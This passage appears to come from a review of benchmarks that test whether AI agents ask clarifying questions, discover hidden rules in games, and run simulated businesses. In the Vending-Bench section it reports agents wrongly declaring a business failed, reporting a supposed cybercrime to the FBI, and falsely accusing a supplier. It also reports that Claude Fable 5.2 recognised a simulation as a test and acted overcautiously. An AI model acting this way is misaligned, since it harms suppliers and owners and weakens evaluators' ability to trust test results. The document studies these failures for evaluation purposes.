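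A multiple-choice list also signals to the agent that it may need to ask a question. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes that cue by having agents plan trips for a simulated traveller, played by another language model. The traveller starts with basic details and reveals preferences indirectly, and only when the agent asks about something relevant or after several turns without progress. For example, a traveller who wants direct flights might say that they keep a tight schedule and like to minimise time in transit. The agent then picks from a mixture of good, bad and irrelevant options.

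When models could recommend only one option for each part of a trip, such as the flight or hotel, none uncovered more than about 26% of the user's preferences by asking. When Qian and colleagues allowed several options and counted the best one, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, although the share of preferences it uncovered by asking fell from 24% to 13%. It did well by offering more options, which can be a sensible way to handle an unknown preference. A shop agent usually can't do this with the owner's money, because it has to pay for every option it tries.

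### Asking in the middle of a job

Customer service combines all three kinds of gap. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent a simulated customer, a database and a written company policy. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. Her instructions include her name and postcode but no order number, and if she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money. The agent has to get the details from her, look up the order, and refuse anything the policy forbids. In the airline tasks, for example, it can't change a basic economy ticket but can suggest cancelling and rebooking.

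At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. This makes grading easy, but an agent that issues a refund without the confirmation the policy requires can still pass, so the check doesn't fully test whether the agent had permission. Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, pass^1 is 75%, while pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%, because only 15 of the 28 possible pairs of runs contain two successes. In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%.

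In τ-bench, a failed run could mean that the agent handled the customer badly or reasoned badly about the order. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by adding phone repairs in which the customer also has to act, for instance by turning off airplane mode. It also runs the same repairs in a second mode where the agent controls the phone itself. Success was around 20 percentage points lower when the agent had to work through the customer, so a large part of the difficulty came from communicating and coordinating.

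Software work has the opposite problem, since its best-known tests usually don't let agents ask questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real programs and normally can't ask anything. The test's designers had already removed reports that were too vague. For *Ambig-SWE*, GPT-4o shortened each report, cutting details such as error messages. The study compared agents with the full report, agents with the short report, and agents with the short report that had to question a simulated user who knew the rest. Asking improved results by up to 74% over the short report alone. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its performance with the full report.

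In a second experiment, the agents got either version at random and could decide whether to ask questions. With a mild reminder that questions were allowed, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the short reports and asked needlessly on 8% of the full ones. When the instructions stressed that questions were critical to success, those figures fell to 18% and 3%. But Qwen 3 Coder, from Alibaba, never asked, however strongly the instructions encouraged it. Llama 3.1 70B, told to check carefully that it had everything it needed, asked on 91% of the short reports and 95% of the full ones, so one couldn't tell from its questions whether it had noticed a gap.

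The Claude Sonnet models also tended to read the code first and then ask only about what they couldn't find there. Other models immediately asked for details that were already in the files. In the shop example, this would be like asking the owner for the wholesaler's price list when it was already in the inbox.

Sometimes the agent only needs to wait for the user to say more, without asking a question. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, Jay wants to know when he will be ready for a snowball fight. He can make 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, which suggests three hours. The last piece reveals that two melt every 15 minutes, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. Across six kinds of task, the 15 models did 39% worse on average than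 when they got the complete instructions at once. Laban and Hayashi also gave the models all the pieces together as a list, to check that the rewording hadn't caused the drop. When the pieces came one at a time, models often guessed the missing details, answered too early, and then relied too much on their first answer.

Nobody had told these models that more information was coming. This is realistic, because users rarely announce that they have forgotten something. But it means the experiment measured the models' default behavior, which a one-sentence warning might have changed.

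### What newer models do

Companies have since replaced the models tested in 2024 and 2025. In newer tests, models do better on the easy cases but still have some of the same problems on harder ones. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended QuestBench to problems with up to four missing values and tested models including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models solved the school mathematics problems so reliably that the researchers had to write harder ones.

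A guessing game illustrates the idea. If the player knows only that an animal can swim, it might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether it has gills is enough if it is a shark. If it isn't, the player still needs to know whether it lays eggs and has feathers. In the logic problems, the models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one only 0.6% of the time. But when two values were missing, they underestimated how many were missing about four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model identified exactly the right pair more than 40% of the time. They often stopped asking too soon. A bad first question did little harm if the model kept looking, so continuing to look seems to matter more than choosing a good first question.

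These models could solve the logic problems when they had all the missing values, so their weakness was in finding out what they needed. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including two of the newest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 messier web tasks, such as ordering food or sending an email. A simulated user rewrote each instruction in the voice of one of 44 characters, for example a retired person with little technical experience, and answered up to five questions. Average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rewritten ones.

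The agents asked only 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and just 24% of those were about something the user had left out. But more questions would not have helped much in 59.9% of the cases where the new wording lowered the score, because the agent had picked up on what the user wanted and still got it wrong. Only 17.1% of the cases were due purely to something the user had never mentioned.

Li, Cao and colleagues tested this by forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Completion on the rewritten requests barely changed, from 0.434 to 0.421. On tasks with the original instructions that required an action, completion fell from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated user answered with constraints that weren't in the instruction. The grader still checked the original task, so an agent could lose points for doing what the user had just asked. The result is good evidence that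 compulsory questions don't improve scores, but weaker evidence that they make the service worse.

The same problem arose when users told agents to check with them before acting. In one task, a simulated older user wanted to hire a freelancer and asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The agent stopped before sending the offer. The grader failed it, but the user rated it five out of five. Stops that users had requested made up 11.2% of all cases that lost points.

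In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) also report over-asking. They found that models often commit to one reading of a vague question by default. When prompted to ask for clarification, the models either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Li, Wu and Meng instead trained a model with two rewards. One depends on how much more likely the correct answer becomes after the user replies, so it roughly rewards the model for the information it gains. The other depends on whether the original question was ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask.

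### Is it fair to require questions?

The argument for requiring questions is that if reasoning means drawing conclusions that respond to evidence, it includes working out which missing evidence would change the conclusion. In the egg problem, a model has to work backwards from the number of eggs left to the number Janet started with, the same kind of step it would take to solve the problem. Similarly, a new manager told only to "make money" would probably ask about the budget on the first day, and an owner who later found the account empty would not accept "nobody mentioned a limit" as an excuse.

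One objection is that models may fail to ask questions out of habit, because companies train and prompt them to answer at once. The evidence partly supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 missed far fewer gaps when its instructions encouraged questions, and in AM-Bench, agents asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. In Firestone's terms, some of the failure is one of performance, not competence. But habit can't explain all of it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues told their models to look for missing values, and the models still chose the wrong ones. The distinction also makes little difference to a user who has lost money.

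A second objection is that many benchmarks forbid questions. Those benchmarks can't show that an agent is unable to ask. They can still show whether it notices missing information, if the grader gives credit for stating an assumption or making a cautious choice. When people are available, agents do sometimes ask them for help, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

Simulated users are a more serious problem. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 real people playing the customers, and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. A person might start by saying only that they need help with a return, while a simulator might also give a full name, email address, order number and date. An agent that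 never asks for an order number may therefore still do well with simulators. People also got annoyed, while simulators politely tried something else.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that success on τ-bench varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer. It also found that simulators made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so a tester can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed amount. One remedy is to use problems like those in QuestBench, where the right question doesn't depend on how a simulator plays the user. Another, which Zhou and colleagues recommend, is to run most comparisons with simulators and then check a smaller set of tasks with people.

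The last objection is that an agent's questions can reflect politeness or deference as well as reasoning. An agent that asks "Shall I go ahead?" before every order may look careful without having noticed anything, like the Llama model that questioned nearly every report. Another agent may have reasoned well, concluded that the user almost certainly wants safety, and proceeded without asking. Counting questions would wrongly rank the first agent higher. The tester should check whether each question asks for missing information that would change the plan. Requests for permission need a separate score because there the user wants deference, just as a contractor should call a client before increasing the bill, even after correctly guessing that the client would approve.

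### What a fair test needs

A fair test must allow the agent to ask questions and provide someone to answer them. It also needs some tasks with complete instructions, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues had, to check whether the agent knows when not to ask. *CLEAT* (2026), which describes a method for training agents to clarify, reports both how often agents ask and how often they are right about whether to ask. Agents trained with its method asked about vague instructions 85.6% of the time, and were right about whether to ask 83.95% of the time across vague and complete instructions. Methods that led agents to ask about equally often could differ a lot in how often the agents were right.

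Finally, the test has to state the penalty for asking a question. Huang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they treated all questions as equally burdensome, although getting an answer can be slow or risky, as with a medical test. Without a penalty, an agent has no reason to limit its questions. The example of the safe and risky plans shows how much the penalty matters. Suppose the instruction states the user's attitude to risk in only half of the tasks. The table gives the average result per task for three simple policies.

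| Cost of a question | Never asks | Always asks | Asks only when something is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.4 | 13.0 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| 8 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

When questions cost little, an agent that always asks does almost as well as one that can recognise a gap, so the test barely distinguishes them. At a cost of 5, always asking becomes the worst policy, and recognising gaps clearly helps. At a cost of 8, which is more than the answer is worth, even an agent that asks only when something is missing does slightly worse than one that never asks. A tester who runs the same tasks at all three costs can see whether an agent stops asking when a question costs more than its answer is worth. In the shop, the tester could charge the agent's account for each message to the owner and let it read the wholesaler's price list for free.

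## Finding out rules and goals that nobody states

Sometimes an agent has nobody to ask, or the person it asks doesn't know either. Few shop owners could say how many customers they would lose by raising the price of water to $2.50. The agent can still find out by raising the price and watching how sales change.

To find an unstated rule or goal, an agent acts, observes the result, forms a hypothesis that would explain it, and chooses the next action that would best test the hypothesis. It repeats these steps until more testing is no longer worth the effort. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small game. The agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid of letters, each with a hidden effect on the agent's score or energy. Stepping on an A, for example, gains 2 points if the agent's step count is divisible by 3 and loses 1 point otherwise. The agent has to discover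 the rule and write it down.

Suppose the agent lands on an A in the middle of the grid on step 4 and loses a point, then lands on an A at the edge on step 9 and gains two. An A may earn points at the edge, or it may earn points on every third step. Both hypotheses predict a gain of two points for landing on another edge A on step 12, so that result wouldn't help the agent choose between them. Landing on one on step 10 would show which hypothesis is right, because only the edge hypothesis predicts a gain. Step 12 is therefore the better choice for earning points, but step 10 is better for learning the rule.

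The choice between using what one knows and learning more is called the trade-off between exploiting and exploring. In the shop, suppose the usual drink earns $20 a day. A new drink has a 20% chance of earning $30 a day and an 80% chance of earning only $10, and a one-day trial will show which. The trial day earns 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = $14 on average, so it costs $6 in lost profit. But it also gives the agent a 20% chance of earning an extra $10 on every later day, or $2 a day on average. On 1 January, with 364 days to follow, the trial is worth 364 × 2 − 6 = $722. On 30 December, with one day left, it loses $4. An agent that always stocked the drink with the higher expected profit for that day would never try the new one. Real sales vary from day to day, so a reliable trial would take longer and cost more.

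### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is probably the best-known test of this ability. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as green for "go". The instructions to the model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and then cover only the format of its replies. The player therefore has to work out both the rules and what counts as success, which an agent asked to "make me money" has at least been told.

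The foundation wanted to test exploring, building a model of how the game works, identifying the goal, and planning a route to it. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers also ran players that act at random to check that they would succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries, although luck can sometimes win a tutorial level.

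The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a person seeing the game for the first time. For each level, the foundation takes roughly the median action count among the people who finished it, divides it by the agent's count, and squares the result. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, the agent scores (10/20)² = 25%. At 100 actions it would score 1%. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer before a move doesn't lower the score.

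Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the fifth counts five times as much as the first. An agent that finishes all five but always needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. An agent that matches the person on three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. So an agent with a low score may still have learned, but slowly.

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them finished, so 100% is not a typical person's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The best model at launch scored far lower, at 0.5%, though on a harder set.

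### With and without a memory

Scores rose quickly during 2026. The table shows results on 55 games that the foundation holds back for testing commercial models.

| Month | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
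| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize published the Opus 5 score in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and both GPT-6 Astra scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without specifying the setup. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the standard scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

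When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July, it found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began cutting off the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

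ARC Prize replied that a standardised setup keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapted one uses the memory features that the model's provider designed for it. ARC Prize now treats the two setups as measuring different things and labels their results separately.

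OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and quoted only the 99.9% score in its text. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is partly right, since Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard setup at maximum effort. But the headline overstates the harness's role, because OpenAI's best score in the standard setup rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which the adapted harness can't explain.

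The adapted harness also gives the model no hints about the games. Some other harnesses contain human ideas about how to play. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried them on games the researchers hadn't seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The gain looks like skill the researchers had supplied, and it didn't carry over to the other game.

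For a comparison with people, the adapted setup seems fairer, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. In the standard setup, the model keeps only what it writes down, so the test partly measures whether it knows what to record. That ability is useful, but it is different from working out how a game behaves. The setup also changes which model scores higher, since Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness and loses to it on the adapted one. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists separating the model's contribution from the harness's as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems. Running the same model in both setups, as ARC Prize does, at least shows how large the effect is.

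With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected even successful models to need much more exploration than people. Astra's notes used a kind of algebra to record the positions of objects, the rules they followed and the moves still to make.

The companies may have produced some of this skill by giving their models practice, in the way Chollet described. The foundation thinks this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 referred to the puzzles' colours by the correct code numbers, although nobody had given it the code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hid 110 of the 135 games and made them different from the public ones. Models are therefore unlikely to have memorised them, but a company could still train a model on thousands of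 similar games, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

### Longer searches

Most ARC-AGI-3 games take a person a few minutes, while the games in *UltraHorizon* can take an agent more than 400 tool calls. Besides the letter grid, *UltraHorizon* has a puzzle in which five hidden rules transform pairs of letter sequences, and a laboratory for breeding alien organisms that carry three copies of each gene instead of two. At the end, the agent explains the rules and another language model marks the explanation out of 100. The 33 human players averaged 26.5 points, and the best of five models from 2025 averaged 14.3.

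Those models are now old, but their failures are still informative. Some stopped too early. When Luo and colleagues let the models decide when to finish, Alibaba's Qwen3 cut its tool calls in the sequence puzzle from 99 to 25 and scored 6.4 points lower. Others carried on without learning anything. DeepSeek-V3 spent dozens of steps crossing blue organisms with white ones and writing almost the same note each time. Agents also changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell which change had caused the result.

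Luo and colleagues also varied the number of hidden rules in the letter grid and gave one model, GLM-4.5, unlimited attempts. Its score fell from 34.4% with one rule to 5.6% with five, which they attribute to the longer task. But the number of rules it found hardly changed, even though it made more tool calls as rules were added. It found an average of 0.34 rules per run when there was one to find and 0.28 when there were two, three, four or five. So its score fell because there were more rules to find, not because the model got worse at finding them.

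ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gives agents much more time. Its 134 tasks include scientific modelling, large software projects and machine-checked proofs, and took human experts an average of 57 hours. Five models attempted each task three times, for 12 hours each time. Fewer models worked for 28 hours on 80 of the tasks and for 72 hours on 18 of them. An agent can get fast feedback by running its own tests as often as it likes. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which checks it against hidden cases and returns a score or comments. This keeps the agent from being misled by its own tests when they are too easy.

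Averaged over all the tasks, the scores closely followed this curve:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, Smax is the score the agent would eventually approach, tmid is the time it needs to get halfway there, and β controls how suddenly it improves. Suppose Smax is 60, tmid is two hours and β is 1. The agent then has 30 points after two hours, 40 after four and 48 after eight, so each doubling adds less. Scores from the first 6.5 hours were enough to predict those for the rest of the 12 hours to within about a point. Scores on single tasks were far less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

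The curve records the best score so far, so it can never fall, and it would rise even for an agent that just kept guessing. Agents that kept their experience did better than agents that repeatedly started afresh, which is better evidence of learning. *EdgeBench* also estimates that learning speed has doubled about every three months across models released since September 2025. But these agents know what they are supposed to produce, so the benchmark tests learning how to reach a goal more than finding out what the goal is.

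### Compared with a profit figure

Success at these games is better evidence of reasoning than a profit. A shop can make money because the summer was hot or because the agent already knew what sells. Background knowledge helps much less in a game with unfamiliar rules, and an agent that tries everything loses points for each wasted move. *UltraHorizon* goes further by grading the agent's written conclusions about the rules. An agent that writes "sometimes +2, sometimes −1" gets no credit for the letter A, because it hasn't said when each happens. However, an agent could also lose credit for a rule it understands well enough to use but describes badly.

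Simulated businesses contain hidden rules too, such as the effects of the advertising channels in CEO-Bench, but an agent may profit without discovering them. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money but came 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. In total, the models went back to an honest supplier for the same item 8,647 times, but 16 of the 18 showed no clear sign of getting the price down as the year went on.

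In a game, a tester can also compare an agent's reasoning with the actual rules, which is rarely possible in a real market. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff wrote out a winning strategy for each public game and had coding agents look for where the models' reasoning departed from it. The human action count is less fundamental. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) treats human play as a reference for diagnosing a system rather than a definition of reasoning. That seems right, because an agent might explore slowly and still draw sound conclusions.

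The games leave out a lot of what makes a business difficult. ARC Prize itself points out that the games' rules are fixed and their goals closed-ended. Nothing moves until the player does. But a rival may open across the road from a shop and make last month's price test worthless. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model's results impressive but expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported user complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra alongside its perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

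Mistakes in the games also have minor consequences. A player who loses can restart the level, and the only penalty is a higher action count. In a business, an agent that doubles the price of water as an experiment may lose customers permanently, and one that experiments by sending a supplier a false complaint has wronged that supplier. To explore well, the agent therefore has to judge which experiments are too risky or unfair to try, and none of these games tests that judgment.

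Finally, each ARC-AGI-3 game has a single goal, set by its designer. The agent has to infer that goal but never has to weigh it against another. A shop owner, by contrast, may want both high profits and few complaints, and an agent running the shop can't learn from experiments on customers how much profit the owner would give up to avoid a complaint.

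## Simulated businesses scored by final balance

In a simulated business, an agent can permanently lose its customers or go bankrupt without harming anyone, and a tester can then rerun the same year with a different agent. The best-known example is probably Andon Labs' vending machine simulation, which has had two versions.

### The 2025 vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, charged it $2 a day, and stopped the run after 2,000 messages. The agent found wholesalers with a search engine and ordered by email, while a second agent did physical work such as filling the slots. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies. It also generated three numbers for each product: a normal price, the usual daily sales at that price, and how strongly sales respond to price changes.

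Each day, a program calculated sales from these numbers and adjusted them for the weather, the season, the day of the week and the variety on offer. Suppose a bottle costs the agent $1, sells ten a day at $2, and loses 2% of its sales for every 1% increase in price. At $2.20 it sells eight a day, and the daily profit falls from $10 to $9.60. The agent didn't see the formula, so it had to try different prices and watch how sales changed.

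Many runs failed because the agent made the small mistake of assuming that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in the supplier's confirmation email. It told its helper to stock them, but they often arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have tried again in the afternoon. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the account was still charged the $2 fee, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived, and eventually gave the supplier one second to pay it back. For about 1,300 messages, OpenAI's o3-mini typed out the names of its tools instead of calling them.

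These failures don't seem to come from a full memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it more memory.

The score was net worth, which counted unsold stock at its wholesale price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. Only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash, and it wasn't the run with the highest net worth. In the highest-scoring run, the agent had kept ordering new products while the storeroom was already full of them, so whether it managed the business best depends on how the tester values unsold stock.

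### Vending-Bench 2

In the current version, Andon Labs scores only the bank balance after a simulated year. The agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, and a run ends early if it can't pay for more than ten days in a row. An agent that does nothing therefore runs out of money after 250 days and scores zero. Suppliers may quote absurd prices, switch products after agreeing to a deal, deliver late or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than in 2025. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

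The instructions tell the agent that it will get no help from the company that owns the machine and that only the final balance counts. This removes most of the ambiguity in "make me money", so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would ask the owner a useful question. Scoring only the final balance also makes the last weeks artificial. A bottle bought for $1 on 30 December and still unsold at the end lowers the score by $1, though a real owner would be glad to have it in January.

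The table shows some of the averages that Andon Labs had published by late September 2026. The newer ones come from *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which used six runs per model instead of the usual five.

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
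| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 19 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 times |

Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. Andon Labs reports a margin of error of about $2,100 either way for Claude Opus 5, which is much larger than its lead over Opus 4.7. The balance also leaves out the cost of running the model. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so after fees an owner would have only about $380 more with Astra.

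Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model identified the simulation as a test and recalled from the 2025 paper that each product had a normal price, usual sales and a sensitivity to price. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap, and it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. The same model scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, so its rank probably reflects its caution in this simulation more than an inability to work out how a shop works.

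Andon Labs has estimated that a strong strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, and GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of that. Epoch AI describes the estimate as "skilled-human performance", but nobody earned that amount by playing. The measured human result comes from the 2025 version, in which one person with no knowledge of the task played for five hours, completed 67 simulated days and finished with a net worth of $844. That is a profit of about $5 a day, compared with about $170 a day in the estimate. Because the versions differ and only one beginner was measured, neither figure shows what an experienced shopkeeper would earn in Vending-Bench 2.

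### CEO-Bench

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave agents a much more complicated business. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as pricing, advertising, product development, managing server capacity and negotiating with large clients. It can also search a 19-table database of orders, payments, cancellations and support requests. It does all this by writing Python code, so it can automate decisions that affect thousands of customers.

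The customers belong to 26 groups, and the agent has to pay for market research to discover some of them. Each customer requires a minimum quality that rises with the price, so a customer who accepts a mediocre product at $10 a month may want a much better one at $25. Customers subscribe if the product meets their minimum, and they reconsider every month. Competitors improve their own products, which raises every customer's minimum. The agent never sees these minimums and has to infer them from cancellations, complaints and sales.

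The results of many decisions also take weeks to appear. Advertising costs money immediately, but the customers it brings in pay monthly. Research projects finish after an unpredictable delay. Unhappy customers damage the company's reputation with similar groups. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 had spent all but about $626,000 of its cash by day 30 and ended with $12.6 million.

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. The table shows a selection.

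| | Cash in best run | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07 million | 1 of 3 | 414 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 | 36 |
| Rule-based baseline | $15.76 million | – | 500 |

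Only the top three models ever finished with more money than they started with. The results don't include a null policy, although an agent that spent as little as possible might have beaten most of the other 13 models.

The models also rank quite differently here than in Vending-Bench 2. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top in Vending-Bench 2 but lost 93% of its money in its best run here. Claude Fable 5 averaged only about $5,700 in Vending-Bench 2 but beat every other model here. If both balances mainly measured a general ability to run a business, the rankings should agree more closely.

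### The fixed program that beat the agents

The rule-based baseline in CEO-Bench offers three subscriptions at $12, $25 and $55 a month and never changes the prices. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for one customer group, $200 a day on improving it for everyone, and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to that group. Support spending rises with the number of subscribers. Once a week, the program adjusts server capacity by at most one step to match recent use. If cash drops to $100,000, it stops product development and advertising. It ignores complaints and competitors and never negotiates.

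This program earned $3 million more than the best run of any agent. A high balance in CEO-Bench therefore doesn't require reasoning during the run, so a tester who saw only the $15.76 million balance couldn't infer that a thoughtful manager ran the company.

But the result is much weaker evidence that the agents reasoned badly, because the program had advantages they lacked. Chen and colleagues ran 24 versions of it for the full 500 days each, combining two price lists, two choices of customer group, three spending levels and two cash limits, and reported the best. All 24 used the same random seed (the number that determines the simulator's random events) as the agents' runs, and the agents had no trial runs. The program also always advertised on the most effective channel for its customers, which it took from the simulator's settings, while the agents had to work out the best channel from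 sales records.

By Chollet's account, the program's skill came from the search. Someone could test how much the search contributed by running the winning settings with new seeds, or by letting an agent practise on 24 simulated companies and carry its notes into the next one.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) makes a fairer comparison. Its agents manage 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan and paying 35 yuan each time a worker visits a machine. The baseline program uses only information available to the agents. It estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, weighs the risk of running out against the cost of storage and spoilage, refills the machines weekly, and tests small price changes. It finished with about 211,000 yuan, and its result hardly changed with other random seeds.

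Four of the five agents did worse than this program in every run, with averages between 92,000 and 148,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three runs and averaged 309,000. This result is better evidence of ability than any balance in CEO-Bench, because a sensible textbook rule with the same information earned a third less.

Even so, GPT-6.1 Sol's prices were further from the best ones than any other agent's, and its choice of products was slightly worse than the program's. Much of its lead probably came from keeping its machines fuller, which attracts more customers in this simulator. They were 89% full on average, compared with 65% for the program's. The instructions described in general terms how demand works, so the agent may have read about this effect instead of discovering it. Testing a version of the program that kept its machines equally full would show how much of the lead remains.

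### What the agents did along the way

Chen and colleagues also measured some of the agents' decisions directly. Each customer group in CEO-Bench responds best to one advertising channel, and an agent guessing at random would put 20% of its advertising money there. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 put more than that on the best channel. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run, put less.

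Claude Fable 5 also spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular groups, which competitors find harder to copy. Opus 4.8 spent 51% this way and Grok 4.20 spent 11%. High scores on these two measures don't establish understanding, because the fixed program would score even higher on both. It puts all its advertising on the best channel and about 97% of its development money into one group. To show that an agent has learned something, a tester would need to see these shares rise as sales records accumulate.

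The agents also had to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than the same three weak models. Forecast accuracy is better evidence because the agent has to understand the effects of its own spending. But an agent that does very little can also forecast its cash accurately, so the tester should compare each forecast with a simple guess.

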